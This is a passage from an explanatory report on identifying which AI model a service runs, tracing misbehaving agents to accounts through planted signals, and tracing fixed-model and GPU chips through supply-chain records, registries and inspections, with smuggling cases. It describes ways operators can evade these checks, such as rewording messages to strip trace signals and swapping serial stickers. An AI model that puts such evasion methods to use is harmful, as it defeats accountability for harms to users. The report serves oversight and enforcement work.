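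The serving software also affects a model's output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B with several popular programs on the same type of GPU, one request at a time and at temperature zero. The model solved about 84 percent of a set of school maths problems with most of the programs but only 74 percent with Ollama. On difficult science questions, its answers under Ollama departed from the reference as early as the 12th token. Pape and colleagues attribute these differences partly to default settings, which an investigator could correct, and partly to rounding.

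An HC1 should avoid some of these problems. Its wiring does the multiplications by the base weights, so an operator can't switch to software that does them differently. According to *Ankhdjet*, Taalas's patent filing describes a chip that reads each weight as a digital bit before multiplying, which should make it less sensitive to electrical noise than chips that compute with analogue signals. The filing does not disclose what happens after that, so it is unclear whether the order of additions can depend on load.

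Nobody seems to have published a test of whether two HC1 cards give identical answers to the same prompt, or whether one card gives the same answer twice. The test would be easy to run, since at Taalas's claimed speed a card would generate a thousand 100-token answers in about six seconds.

Even if the HC1 passed, it would not be the only hardware that could. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites one experiment in which GPUs regenerated text with over 98 percent identical tokens, and another, EigenAI, that achieved perfect repeatability on a fixed type of GPU. But operators have to set up their servers for this, and many apparently don't. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found that repeatability differed between models offered as commercial services. For one model it also varied with the route used to reach it, and for another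 it varied between days. An investigator should therefore measure how often repeated runs of the reference match each other before counting mismatches against a suspect.

### With only the outputs

The regulator in the health-advice example could reach the model only through a website. The operator controls the temperature there, and chat services usually set it above zero. If the site gives the reference's token with a probability of 70 percent at each prompt, even a genuine copy would match on all 200 prompts only about once in 10³¹ attempts, so an exact comparison is useless.

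Hidden instructions are just as disruptive, because the investigator can't give the reference model the same input without knowing them. Even small additions can affect the comparison. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date before the user's question. Cooper and colleagues found that when their test runs spanned two days, the change of date alone altered the share of prompts that diverged between GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points.

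The usual solution is to compare collections of answers instead of single ones. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends keeping the prompts, the settings and the region the requests come from the same, then collecting repeated answers from each service and from a reference copy. A statistical test then assesses whether a service's answers and the reference answers could have come from the same source.

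Model Equality Testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2024, was an early method of this kind. It measures how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two, and treats the sources as different if the similarity between collections is too low to be chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. On maths and science questions, answers that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from those of OpenAI's own service. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, since a difference might appear with other prompts or a larger sample.

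A newer method needs only one answer per prompt from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer with many that the reference model generates for the same prompt, and ranks them all by how probable their tokens are under that model. If the service runs the reference model, its answers should appear at every rank equally often. A different model's answers tend to cluster towards one end. However, the test can flag trivial differences. One service hosting Mistral looked suspicious because it dropped a space at the start of each answer.

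If a service also reports the probabilities of possible tokens, the investigator can compare those directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test in which the investigator requests a single token many times from each of two services and compares the average probabilities. A public website would rarely show these numbers.

The main weakness of all these methods is that honest operators also change the text, by adjusting the temperature, penalising repetition or adding instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this. The investigator needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, and the test works as follows:

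1. Send 200 different prompts to the service and collect one answer to each.
2. Run each answer through the claimed model and calculate how improbable its tokens are, compared with text that the model would typically produce. The score is in standard deviations.
3. Find the single temperature that brings the average score to zero. This cancels changes that affect all the answers in much the same way.
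4. Count the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest service would produce, flag the service.

To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose the strictest limit that almost never flagged any of them. The limit was 5 to 8 answers out of 200. The audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges and took a few minutes on one GPU.

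They then tested 26 ordinary services that offered either Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9 percent. To measure detection, they replaced 10 percent of the answers with those of another model. When they mixed DeepSeek's answers into those of Qwen or Gemma, the test caught the substitution essentially every time. It caught a smaller Gemma model in 89 percent of audits with short answers and in all audits with long ones.

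Successive versions of a model were much harder to tell apart. When 10 percent of the answers came from Qwen3.8-27B's immediate predecessor, served by an outside company, the test detected it in 33 percent of audits with short answers and 69 percent with long ones. When the predecessor ran on the developer's own platform, the long-answer test almost always missed it, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers.

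Older methods did worse under these conditions. Mei and colleagues adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank test to tolerate the same honest configurations, and neither detected a 10 percent substitution by the main substitute models. That comparison used short answers and a limit of 200 requests, so it doesn't show that the older methods fail at the easier task of telling two completely different services apart.

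The regulator's task is easier in that the health site probably uses one model for every visitor, so all 200 answers would come from it. But the site doesn't name the model, so the regulator would have to test candidates one by one and could miss the right one. Hidden instructions might also make the test reject the right model. When Mei and colleagues tried their test on a service that openly adds its own instructions to Qwen, it rejected Qwen in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. The test might likewise reject Llama 3.1 8B for the health site just because the site instructs the model to sound like a doctor.

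### Fingerprints found and planted

An investigator can look for traits that distinguish many models, rather than test one candidate at a time. *AdaptPrint* (2026) calls such a trait a "fingerprint" if it arises from the model itself and a "watermark" if someone put it there on purpose. Other papers call deliberate marks "planted fingerprints".

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well ordinary text identifies a model. They collected answers to 799 prompts from models from eight families and trained a simple classifier on features such as word choice, grammar and formatting. Given one new answer, the classifier named the right model 81 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56 percent after another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed the formatting and punctuation.

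The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the type and length of text. In a test with prompts from a source it had not seen in training, it was right about 95 percent of the time for arguments and advice but only 36 percent for rewriting tasks, where the prompt determines most of the answer. With 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text, accuracy was between 22 and 27 percent. A visitor's complaint that quotes one piece of bad advice may therefore not contain enough text to identify the model, so the regulator should collect long answers to open questions.

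The classifier also has to pick one of the eight models it was trained on, even if the health site runs a different one. And the evidence is weaker within a model family, as with the statistical tests. From a single answer, the classifier could tell Llama 3.1 8B from the 70-billion-weight version 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

*AgentProv* (2026) compares models by their choice of tools instead of their style. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending email, and records how often the model picks each one. A statistical test compares these frequencies with those of a reference. An advantage is that an instruction about health advice might not change which email program a model prefers, and the experiments included five models with injected instructions to check this kind of case. But a visitor to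 an ordinary website usually can't offer the model tools, so the method is better suited to services for developers.

A developer can avoid relying on a model's natural traits by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then check for the model with a single question. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists the changes such a mark has to survive: further training with adapters, merging with other models, removal of some weights, rounding to 8 or 4 bits, and added instructions. Putting a model on an HC1 involves at least rounding, and the chip's 3-bit weights are coarser than either level of rounding listed.

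The company has to plant the mark in a fixed-model chip's weights before it orders the masks. Nobody can then remove it from the base weights, though an adapter might suppress it. Taalas could have planted one in its copy of Llama by retraining the public weights before it built the chip. Such a mark would distinguish Taalas's version of the model from everyone else's, which natural fingerprints might not. It would not prove that the answers came from a fixed-model chip, because Taalas's version could also run from a file.

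### Adapters and rounded weights

An investigator may want to recognise the base model despite an adapter or to detect the adapter itself, and these are different problems. Modarres and colleagues studied adapter detection with Llama 3.1 8B, the HC1's model. They trained adapters on two sets of maths problems and applied them at strengths from 5 to 100 percent. On average, their classifiers could tell the adapted model's answers from the base model's only 58 to 60 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

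If the classifier is right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 200 answers would be right more than 99 percent of the time. But Modarres and colleagues trained each classifier on answers from the adapter it had to detect, and an investigator usually has no examples from an unknown adapter. An investigator who has the chip could compare its answers before and after a restart. This test would be far more sensitive, since a single changed token could be enough if the chip's answers are repeatable.

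The same result is mildly encouraging for recognising the base model, because answers so alike with and without an adapter mean the adapter has probably left most of Llama's usual style unchanged. However, these adapters were trained for maths, and the test prompts were mostly about other things. An operator who trained an adapter to imitate another model's style could mislead a classifier much more. No experiment here tested that on an HC1.

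Taalas's heavy rounding somewhat reduces the quality of the HC1's output, but it might also make the chip easier to recognise. If the rounding errors follow a stable pattern, an investigator could look for prompts that the HC1 answers differently from ordinary copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

Nobody appears to have tested this, and results from other rounded models are mixed. Zhu and colleagues used maths questions to measure how well their rank test detects rounded models, with 1 as a perfect score. The test scored 0.53 for Llama with 4-bit weights and 0.25 with 8-bit weights, so coarser rounding was easier to detect. For Gemma, the 4-bit score was only 0.30. Mei and colleagues found that services with 4-bit weights almost always passed their test when answers were short. When answers were long, the test flagged 4-bit Gemma services in 2 to 53 percent of audits, depending on the service, and the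 service it flagged most often also added instructions.

Even a clear signature would identify only the rounded weights, not the chip, because a GPU could run the same weights from a file. So a useful experiment would compare an HC1 with a GPU running the same rounded weights, and with GPUs running other 3-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama.

For now, speed may be the better clue. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a Taalas contractor, reports that the HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, while the fastest rival hardware, from Cerebras, reaches about 2,000. If a website produces a new answer at 15,000 tokens a second, it is very likely using an HC1 or something like it. The investigator has to ask for something original, because any server can send stored text quickly. A slow answer is no evidence against an HC1, because the operator can delay it.

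### From an answer to the account behind it

A regulator that knows which model is running may still not know who is running it. Thousands of customers may use the same model through one company's service, and that company's logs are often the quickest way to identify the right customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search such logs, focusing on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending messages or browsing websites.

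The victim of a misbehaving agent can see what it does but not which account pays for its model. The vendor that hosts the model can see every account's requests but doesn't know which of them caused the harm. Chocron and colleagues connect the two with a planted signal:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference number in a message.
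2. It records when the agent read the signal.
3. It asks vendors to search their logs for the signal around that time.
4. The vendor with a match finds the account and can warn or suspend the customer, or give the name to an authority with the legal power to demand it.

The regulator could do this by including a made-up case number in a question to the health site. If the site passes the question to a hosted model, the number will appear in the host's log. In the experiments, the search recovered every reference code the researchers put into a conversation, as long as the operator did not filter the text.

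An operator who wants to hide can destroy the code by first having another program reword every message. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals in the meaning or style of a text, such as a combination of writing habits. They chose five such properties at random from a list, worked them into the text, and counted a match if the vendor's software found at least three or four of them.

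| Setting | Properties required | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knows the full list of properties but not which five the authority chose, and rewrites any it finds. This works well in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. When the authority used nine properties instead of five, the attack still left 84.7 percent of conversations traceable, while doubling the length of the messages and removing more than a quarter of the names and numbers.

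Even a 1.5 percent false-match rate is a practical problem, because if 10,000 conversations were active in the search period, it would produce 150 false matches alongside the real one. A stricter setting, which requires six of nine properties to match, cuts the rate to 0.2 percent, or 20 conversations, but finds only 79 percent of the marked ones. At either setting, the vendor would need further evidence to identify the real match. The test conversations were also synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. A reference code has neither weakness, so it is the better method to try first unless the operator is known to filter messages.

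The method depends on a vendor that processes the requests and keeps logs. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run on the operator's own equipment. If the health site's operator rents access to an HC1 over the internet, as developers could through Taalas's interface, the company that runs the card may have a log entry linked to an account. If the operator owns the card, the question goes from the website to the operator's server and into the chip, and no outside model vendor receives it. Any log belongs to the operator, who can delete it or choose not to keep one.

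The same is true of a GPU that the operator owns. In both cases the regulator would find nothing in vendors' logs, but it would also find nothing if it missed the right vendor or searched after that vendor had deleted its records. If the operator owns an HC1, the regulator would have to find the operator some other way, such as through the website's hosting and payment records or the card's sales records.

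## Following the records from foundry to user

Every company that handles a chip keeps some record of it, mainly to bill customers and trace defects. A regulator who has found a card can follow these records back to the factory, or start at the factory and follow them forward to every card that contains a certain model. The factory records of a fixed-model chip also show which model it contains, while a GPU's factory records can't show which model it will run. Later records should lead to the current owner, but they are much easier to falsify. Smugglers of Nvidia chips have allegedly falsified several kinds.

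### From the mask order to the packaged chip

The first manufacturing record of a fixed-model chip is the order for its masks. The designer and the mask maker both keep the job number and version. The foundry then logs which masks it used on which wafers. Foundries usually move wafers through the factory in lots of 25 and engrave a number on each wafer. About 60 chips the size of the HC1 (815 square millimetres) fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so a full lot has about 1,500 chips, some of them defective.

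Test equipment checks each chip while it is still on the wafer and logs the result with the chip's position. The packaging company then discards the failures and prints a date and batch code on each finished package. Once a chip has been cut out, nothing visible on it shows which wafer it came from or where on the wafer it was. To keep chips traceable to that position, many designers have the tester burn a unique number into tiny fuses on each one. Without that number, a package can be traced only to its batch.

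| Record | Who keeps it | What it can prove | Who else can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask order | Designer and mask maker | Which layout the masks carry | The foundry |
| Wafer lot log | Foundry | Which wafers it printed with those masks, and how many | The designer, in part |
| Test log | Foundry or a test company | Which chips worked, and their numbers if they have any | The designer |
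| Packaging log | Packaging company | Which lot went into which batch of packages | The designer |
| Card serial number | Board maker | Which chip or batch is on which card | Anyone can read the number, but not the log behind it |
| Server build list | Server builder | Which cards went into which server | The buyer |
| Invoice and delivery note | Distributor | Who paid, and where the goods went first | The buyer, and customs if the goods cross a border |
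| Inventory | Buyer | Where the buyer claims to keep the server | Auditors, if the buyer lets them in |

Some of the masks used to make a fixed-model chip carry the model's weights, unlike a GPU's masks, which are the same whichever model the GPU later runs. Someone with one fixed-model card can therefore trace it from its serial number back to the package batch, the wafer lot, the masks and finally the weights.

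If the mask order contains only a product code, the last step depends on the designer's own record of the weights. The designer could strengthen that record by adding a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. It would prove which file the designer named, but an inspector would still have to compare the masks with the weights to confirm that the chip contains them.

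In an order of 200,000 chips, all have the same mask record, so the mask order can't identify an individual chip. The lot log narrows the search to about 1,500. To narrow it further, the tracer depends on the number in the fuses or the serial number on the card.

If the foundry's mask and lot records are complete, they set an upper limit on how many hardware copies of the model exist, and ordinary AI models have no equivalent records. A log of 130 lots means at most 195,000 chips.

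The count has to include chips that fail testing. If a lot has 1,500 chips and 1,100 pass, the other 400 should appear in a scrap log. A dishonest packaging company could sell them instead of scrapping them, and a chip with a minor fault might still produce sensible text. The log also has to cover half-finished wafers, since those from one lot could be finished with two different models.

### From the card to the buyer

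These early records come from a few large companies that depend on each other for repeat business. After the card leaves the board maker, the number of companies involved grows quickly, and most deal only with their immediate neighbours in the chain.

The best-documented example is Nvidia, which sells directly to computer makers rather than to the data centres that end up with the chips. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia requires these customers to obey export controls but can see very little after that. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the smuggling happens among "our customers' customers' customer".

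A tracer therefore has to go from one company to the next, often across borders. Any of them may refuse to answer or may have closed, and a court order from one country doesn't bind a company in another. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that neither exporters nor US officials have a reliable way to know who holds AI chips after export.

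Sellers try to find out where servers will go after the sale by asking the buyer for an end-user certificate stating who will use them and where. This is often the only document in the chain that covers more than one sale. But the buyer signs it before the servers arrive, so it records only a stated intention, and the buyer may be lying.

Companies already keep most of these records, so collecting them costs little. The main expense is connecting records from different companies and checking that they are true. Lying costs less than checking. CNAS notes that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose it.

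### Registries and linked records

With a central chip registry, a tracer would not have to search company by company. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes something close to a registry, in which companies would notify the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, whenever they export or re-export a controlled AI chip or transfer its ownership. The bureau could then look up the last declared owner of any chip reported to it.

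Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further. Their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Their method has two stages:

1. Establish where all the AI chips are at some starting date. Countries declare their chips and inspectors visit to count them, or monitors record new chips as they leave the factory.
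2. Keep every chip under observation from then on, with security cameras in the data centres or with hardware that reports its own location.

This would be a chain of custody that starts at the foundry. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately with existing technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. MIRI's *Summary* compares these inspections with those under the START nuclear weapons treaty, and adds that inspectors could examine chips for tampering.

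Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres for two main reasons. The first is that developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites, but fixed-model chips can't be used for training, so this reason doesn't apply to them. The second is that only a few companies can make advanced chips, which is at least as good a reason to track fixed-model chips. By counting those chips, monitors would also be counting copies of a known model.

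Such a registry might still leave out fixed-model chips, because the main worry behind it is the training of dangerous new models. Scher and Thiergart even recommend developing chips that can only do inference. A government that accepted this reasoning might exempt the HC1 because no one could use it to train a dangerous new model. To trace copies of models, the registry would have to include such chips and record each one's mask version. The registrar could then list the declared owners of every chip that contains a particular model.

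A more modest approach leaves the records with the companies and links them. According to the project page for *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), operators of critical infrastructure have only a limited ability to get trustworthy information about where their components came from. The final version of the framework, published in September 2026, describes how manufacturers could link their records cryptographically while disclosing only selected parts (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026).

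Each company can link its record to the previous company's by including a hash of that earlier record. If the foundry later changed its lot log, the hash in the packaging company's record would no longer match. With selective disclosure, the foundry could let an investigator see which masks it used for a lot without revealing the price or the number of defects.

The framework covers manufacturing in general and is not a registry of AI chips. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* says companies can keep their existing industry standards alongside it, and that example software is still in final review. The framework would probably work best for the early part of the chain, where a few established companies have reasons to cooperate. A shell company that buys servers to smuggle them has no such reason, and it could produce a correctly linked record of a false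 delivery, since a hash protects a record from later changes but doesn't make it true.

A central registry has the same weakness unless somebody checks the entries. A database of several million chips is small, so most of the cost would be for inspectors. In 2025 CNAS put the bureau's budget at $191 million a year and supported a White House request to raise it to $313 million. It estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the bureau spent about $55 million on enforcement in a year. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that a location signal from the chip would be the cheapest way to check.

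### What a random inspection can find

An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre's list has 10,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 200 of them, or 2 percent. The inspector picks 150 serial numbers from the list at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 98 percent chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

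1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent. If only 20 chips are missing, or 0.2 percent, the same inspection will probably find nothing:

1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

| Missing from 10,000 | Chance that 150 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 chips | 95% | about 150 |
| 20 chips | 26% | about 1,400 |
| 1 chip | 1.5% | 9,500 |

The time an inspection takes depends mostly on how small a loss the inspector wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If 2 percent of 100,000 chips were missing, about 150 checks would still be enough. At 15 minutes per chip, which is only a guess, 150 checks would take about 38 hours of work and 1,400 would take about 350 hours.

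How many missing chips an agency can accept depends on the type of chip. An agency that worries about large training runs can probably accept 20 missing GPUs out of 10,000, because 20 GPUs can't train a leading model in any reasonable time. But each HC1 card contains a complete, working copy of a model. If that model were dangerous, even one missing card would matter, and the inspector would have to check nearly all the cards.

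The calculation assumes that the inspector picks individual chips, but smugglers usually take whole servers. Suppose the 10,000 chips sit eight to a server, and 25 of the 1,250 servers are missing. An inspector who saves time by choosing 19 servers at random and checking all 152 chips in them has only a 32 percent chance of finding any missing. Checking one chip in each of 150 servers raises the chance to 96 percent.

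The inspector must also recognise a fake. If smugglers have replaced the missing chips with dummies and the inspector notices only one dummy in ten, a 2 percent loss is as hard to detect as a 0.2 percent loss, and the chance of detecting it drops from 95 to 26 percent. Switching the hardware on would help a lot, because the inspector could send an HC1 a few prompts with known answers, and a dead circuit board couldn't respond.

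Finally, the serial numbers have to come from a list that the data centre's owner doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's shipping records. Otherwise, an owner who has sold 200 chips can leave them off its own inventory, and a check will still find every chip in that inventory.

### How much Nvidia hardware goes missing

Smuggling of Nvidia chips to China is the best evidence of how well these records work when people try to defeat them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which made them valuable contraband.

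CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities from server makers, and pass on part of them. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000, though it warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

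*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated a similar number for 2024, about 169,000 chips, and 280,000 for 2025. Epoch AI combined a count of chips that had left legal channels with an estimate of sales inside China. Because newer chips are faster, it converted the two-year total to the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered; Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 percent.

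In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz later attributed to Epoch AI an estimate of about two million chips for the same two years. That is more than four times the number in Epoch AI's April report, and the difference may reflect newer data or a different way of counting.

Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, as Infobae reported. Huang had gone further in 2025, claiming there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in a 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren of the Senate Banking Committee. At the hearing in December 2026, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're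 This Naive?'*.

The word "insignificant" is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list of publicly alleged cases. Those alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or made itself. However, almost 90 percent of the total comes from the charges US prosecutors brought in March 2026 and the investigation of the Singapore company Megaspeed, and no court has ruled on either case. If all of Megaspeed's supposedly missing chips turned up in its warehouses, the share would fall from a quarter to about 15 percent.

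### Which records failed

The March 2026 charges concern servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that two Supermicro employees and a broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The buyer allegedly lied about being the end user, then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in spring 2025.

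Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped produce false leases for data-centre space, and filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Before a US government inspection, warehouse cameras filmed the broker and an associate loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. The defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

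If the allegations are true, the manufacturing records were accurate throughout. Supermicro had built those servers and sold them to that buyer. But the end-user statement was false, and the serial numbers didn't reliably identify the servers because they were on stickers that anyone could move with a hair dryer. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an earlier report that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection. A number in the chip's fuses is much harder to move, but an inspector has to switch the server on to read it.

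Comparing the buyer's data-centre capacity with its order could have raised the alarm earlier. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts its servers needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was not a red flag. A check on electricity would be weaker for fixed-model chips. A server with ten HC1 cards uses 2,500 watts, so 100 megawatts would power 400,000 cards, and the power used by a few thousand would hardly stand out in an ordinary data centre.

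The main problem in the Megaspeed case was that two sets of records didn't match. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that the company imported around 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Epoch AI, citing the same investigation, notes that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks containing the equivalent of only about 86,000 GPUs. Nvidia said at the time that it had inspected the sites repeatedly and that all the chips were there.

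The gap of 50,000 is 37 percent of the imports, so if an inspector had picked ten serial numbers at random from the import records, there would have been a 99 percent chance that at least one was missing from Nvidia's catalogue. But a missing entry doesn't prove smuggling, because servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, as Huang told the Senate. Huang also said that Nvidia eventually "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

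Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the US announced the investigation without bringing charges. In November 2026 Malaysia was still trying to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had re-exported any servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes as charges brought*. By then Megaspeed had hired a law firm to inventory its GPUs. Nobody could settle the question from existing records, even though the hardware cost at least $4.6 billion.

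Thomas's *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* describes one rack of 72 restricted chips that did turn up in China. Bloomberg found it in Chinese filings, which showed that a company providing services to Megaspeed had used it as security for a $14 million loan. The filings included a serial number, which a public warranty database matched to a rack made by Gigabyte of Taiwan. Bloomberg could not establish how the rack had reached Shanghai or whether Megaspeed was involved, and the sales records that might reveal the route were private.

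In a separate case, Singapore has charged people and companies with lying to Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use their servers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, which supports CNAS's proposal to reward whistleblowers. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. According to Fortune (2025), Singapore's minister said in March 2025 that the government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

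| Case | What allegedly failed | Evidence from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | End-user statements, leases, audits and serial-number stickers | Warehouse cameras |
| Megaspeed | Inventory, which did not match imports | Customs data |
| Rack in Shanghai | Sales records, which were not public | Loan filings and a warranty database |
| Singapore servers | End-user statements, then export records after Malaysia | An anonymous tip |
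| Texas smuggling ring | Product labels, which the smugglers replaced | A federal investigation |
| 2,400 chips in Malaysia | A site inspection, which was soon out of date | News reporting |

The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the Texas smugglers allegedly put a fake company's labels on Nvidia products. In the last case in the table, nobody needed to fake the hardware. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 real chips in a Malaysian data centre, let the inspectors see them, and then shipped them to China. Random sampling would not have helped, since every chip was there on the day of the inspection. Only repeated visits or continuous monitoring would have caught the smuggler, which is why Scher and Thiergart want cameras in addition to chip counts.

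In several of these cases, the useful evidence came from records that the suspects had not prepared for an inspector, such as customs data and loan documents. A registry that relied only on owners' declarations would have contained the same false information as the end-user certificates. A useful registry would need to check those declarations against information from others, such as the manufacturer's shipping records or a landlord's confirmation of a lease.

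Checks before delivery seem to work better. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* describes a second case from March 2026, an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. The seller found it odd that nobody from that company was on the emails. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user, and the sale never went through. The buyer had signed the usual certificate, so a check of the paperwork alone would have let the order pass.

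Who inspects the sites also matters. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro, who benefit from more sales, often carry out the visits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would check customers' sites after delivery and require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that reports which chips they have and where. The extra visits will be more convincing if the inspectors don't benefit from further sales to the customer.

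Fixed-model chips might attract less smuggling than GPUs. Few people would smuggle an HC1 to get a copy of Llama 3.1 8B when they can download the model for free. The incentive would be much stronger if a chip contained a secret, valuable model or was far cheaper to run than anything legally available.

### Devices sold in shops

The records described so far cover expensive equipment sold to businesses. A small model needs only a small chip, which a manufacturer could put in a doorbell or a talking toy, and no registry lists the people who buy toys.

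If such a toy gave a child dangerous advice, tracing the toy to its origin would be fairly easy. The parents would have the toy, and an investigator could open it, read the codes on the chip and use them to trace the batch to the masks and the model. Finding the other toys with the same model would be much harder. About 6,800 chips of 10 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so a single lot could supply around 170,000 toys. The manufacturer's delivery records would show which wholesalers and shops received the toys, but not who bought them.

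A shop's till normally records a barcode, which is the same for every unit of a product. Some electronics shops also scan serial numbers to prevent fraudulent returns. Police could ask a bank who made a card payment. This might identify one buyer, but finding thousands this way would be slow, and it fails if the buyer paid cash or gave the toy away. If a product needs an online account, the manufacturer has a list of users. A toy with a fixed-model chip could work without any connection, so the manufacturer might receive no data from it after the sale.

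The manufacturer of a talking toy would probably have to advertise a recall and hope that the owners see it. A government could require shops to register every buyer, as many countries do with cars, but the list would become outdated as people resold their toys or threw them away. Car registration works largely because owners need number plates to drive legally, which gives them a reason to report a sale that toy owners wouldn't have. A register of toy buyers would also record what people have in their homes, which seems hard to justify for tracing toys.

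## Proving which chip is answering and where it is

Sales records show where a chip was supposed to go. To check whether it is there, an inspector can send it a challenge that only that chip can answer and measure how long the reply takes. A correct answer proves the chip's identity, and the delay sets a maximum distance. This can often show that a chip is outside a particular country, but not which building it is in. The check only works while the chip is switched on and connected to a network, as GPUs in data centres usually are. A fixed-model chip may never need a network, so its maker might have to add most of the parts for these checks.

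### A secret key and a signed reply

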